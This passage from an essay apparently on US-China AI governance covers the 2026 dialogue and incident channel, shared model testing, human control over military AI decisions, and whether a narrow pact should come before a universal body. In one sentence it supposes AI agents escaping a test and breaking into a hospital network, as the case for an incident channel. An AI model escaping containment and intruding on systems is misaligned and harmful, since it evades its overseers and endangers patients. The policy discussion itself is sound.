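The United States and China have started with something much smaller than any of these designs. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI at their summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The dialogue's stated purpose is only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

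The plans became slightly more specific in November, when Bessent said he expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The same report notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

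The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. The second phrase is narrower, since a drone's choice of target is a military decision but seldom a major action. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than that commitment but is vaguer, and neither provides for verification. In the same week, the American government tightened its chip controls, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

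The incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, a quick warning could keep Washington from treating the accident as an attack. But the governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government would also have to report incidents that embarrass its own companies.

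### A small agreement or a universal body first

Supporters of starting with a few countries can point to the 2022 study, which found that treaties tended to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt their safety protocol before extending it to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would give the world only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so nearly all other states would have to join. They think a coalition led by the two countries could attract or pressure them into doing so.

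Nuclear history supports both sides. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, according to a study that Hatz reviews, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared interest in AI yet, except perhaps in avoiding accidents and keeping dangerous models from terrorists.

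A pact between the two leaders could also look like a cartel to everyone else, especially if it limited what other countries may build without offering them anything in return. The ozone treaty's fund helped it avoid this problem.

A small agreement on incident alerts and common tests should probably come first, because only the countries that have the models can issue the alerts and run the tests. It should be open to other countries from the start, and the UN's panel could publish the test methods so that other governments can use them when they buy or approve models. Waiting for every country to agree would give up the one channel that Washington currently accepts. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A list of the incidents that each side must report would be more useful than another statement about human control.
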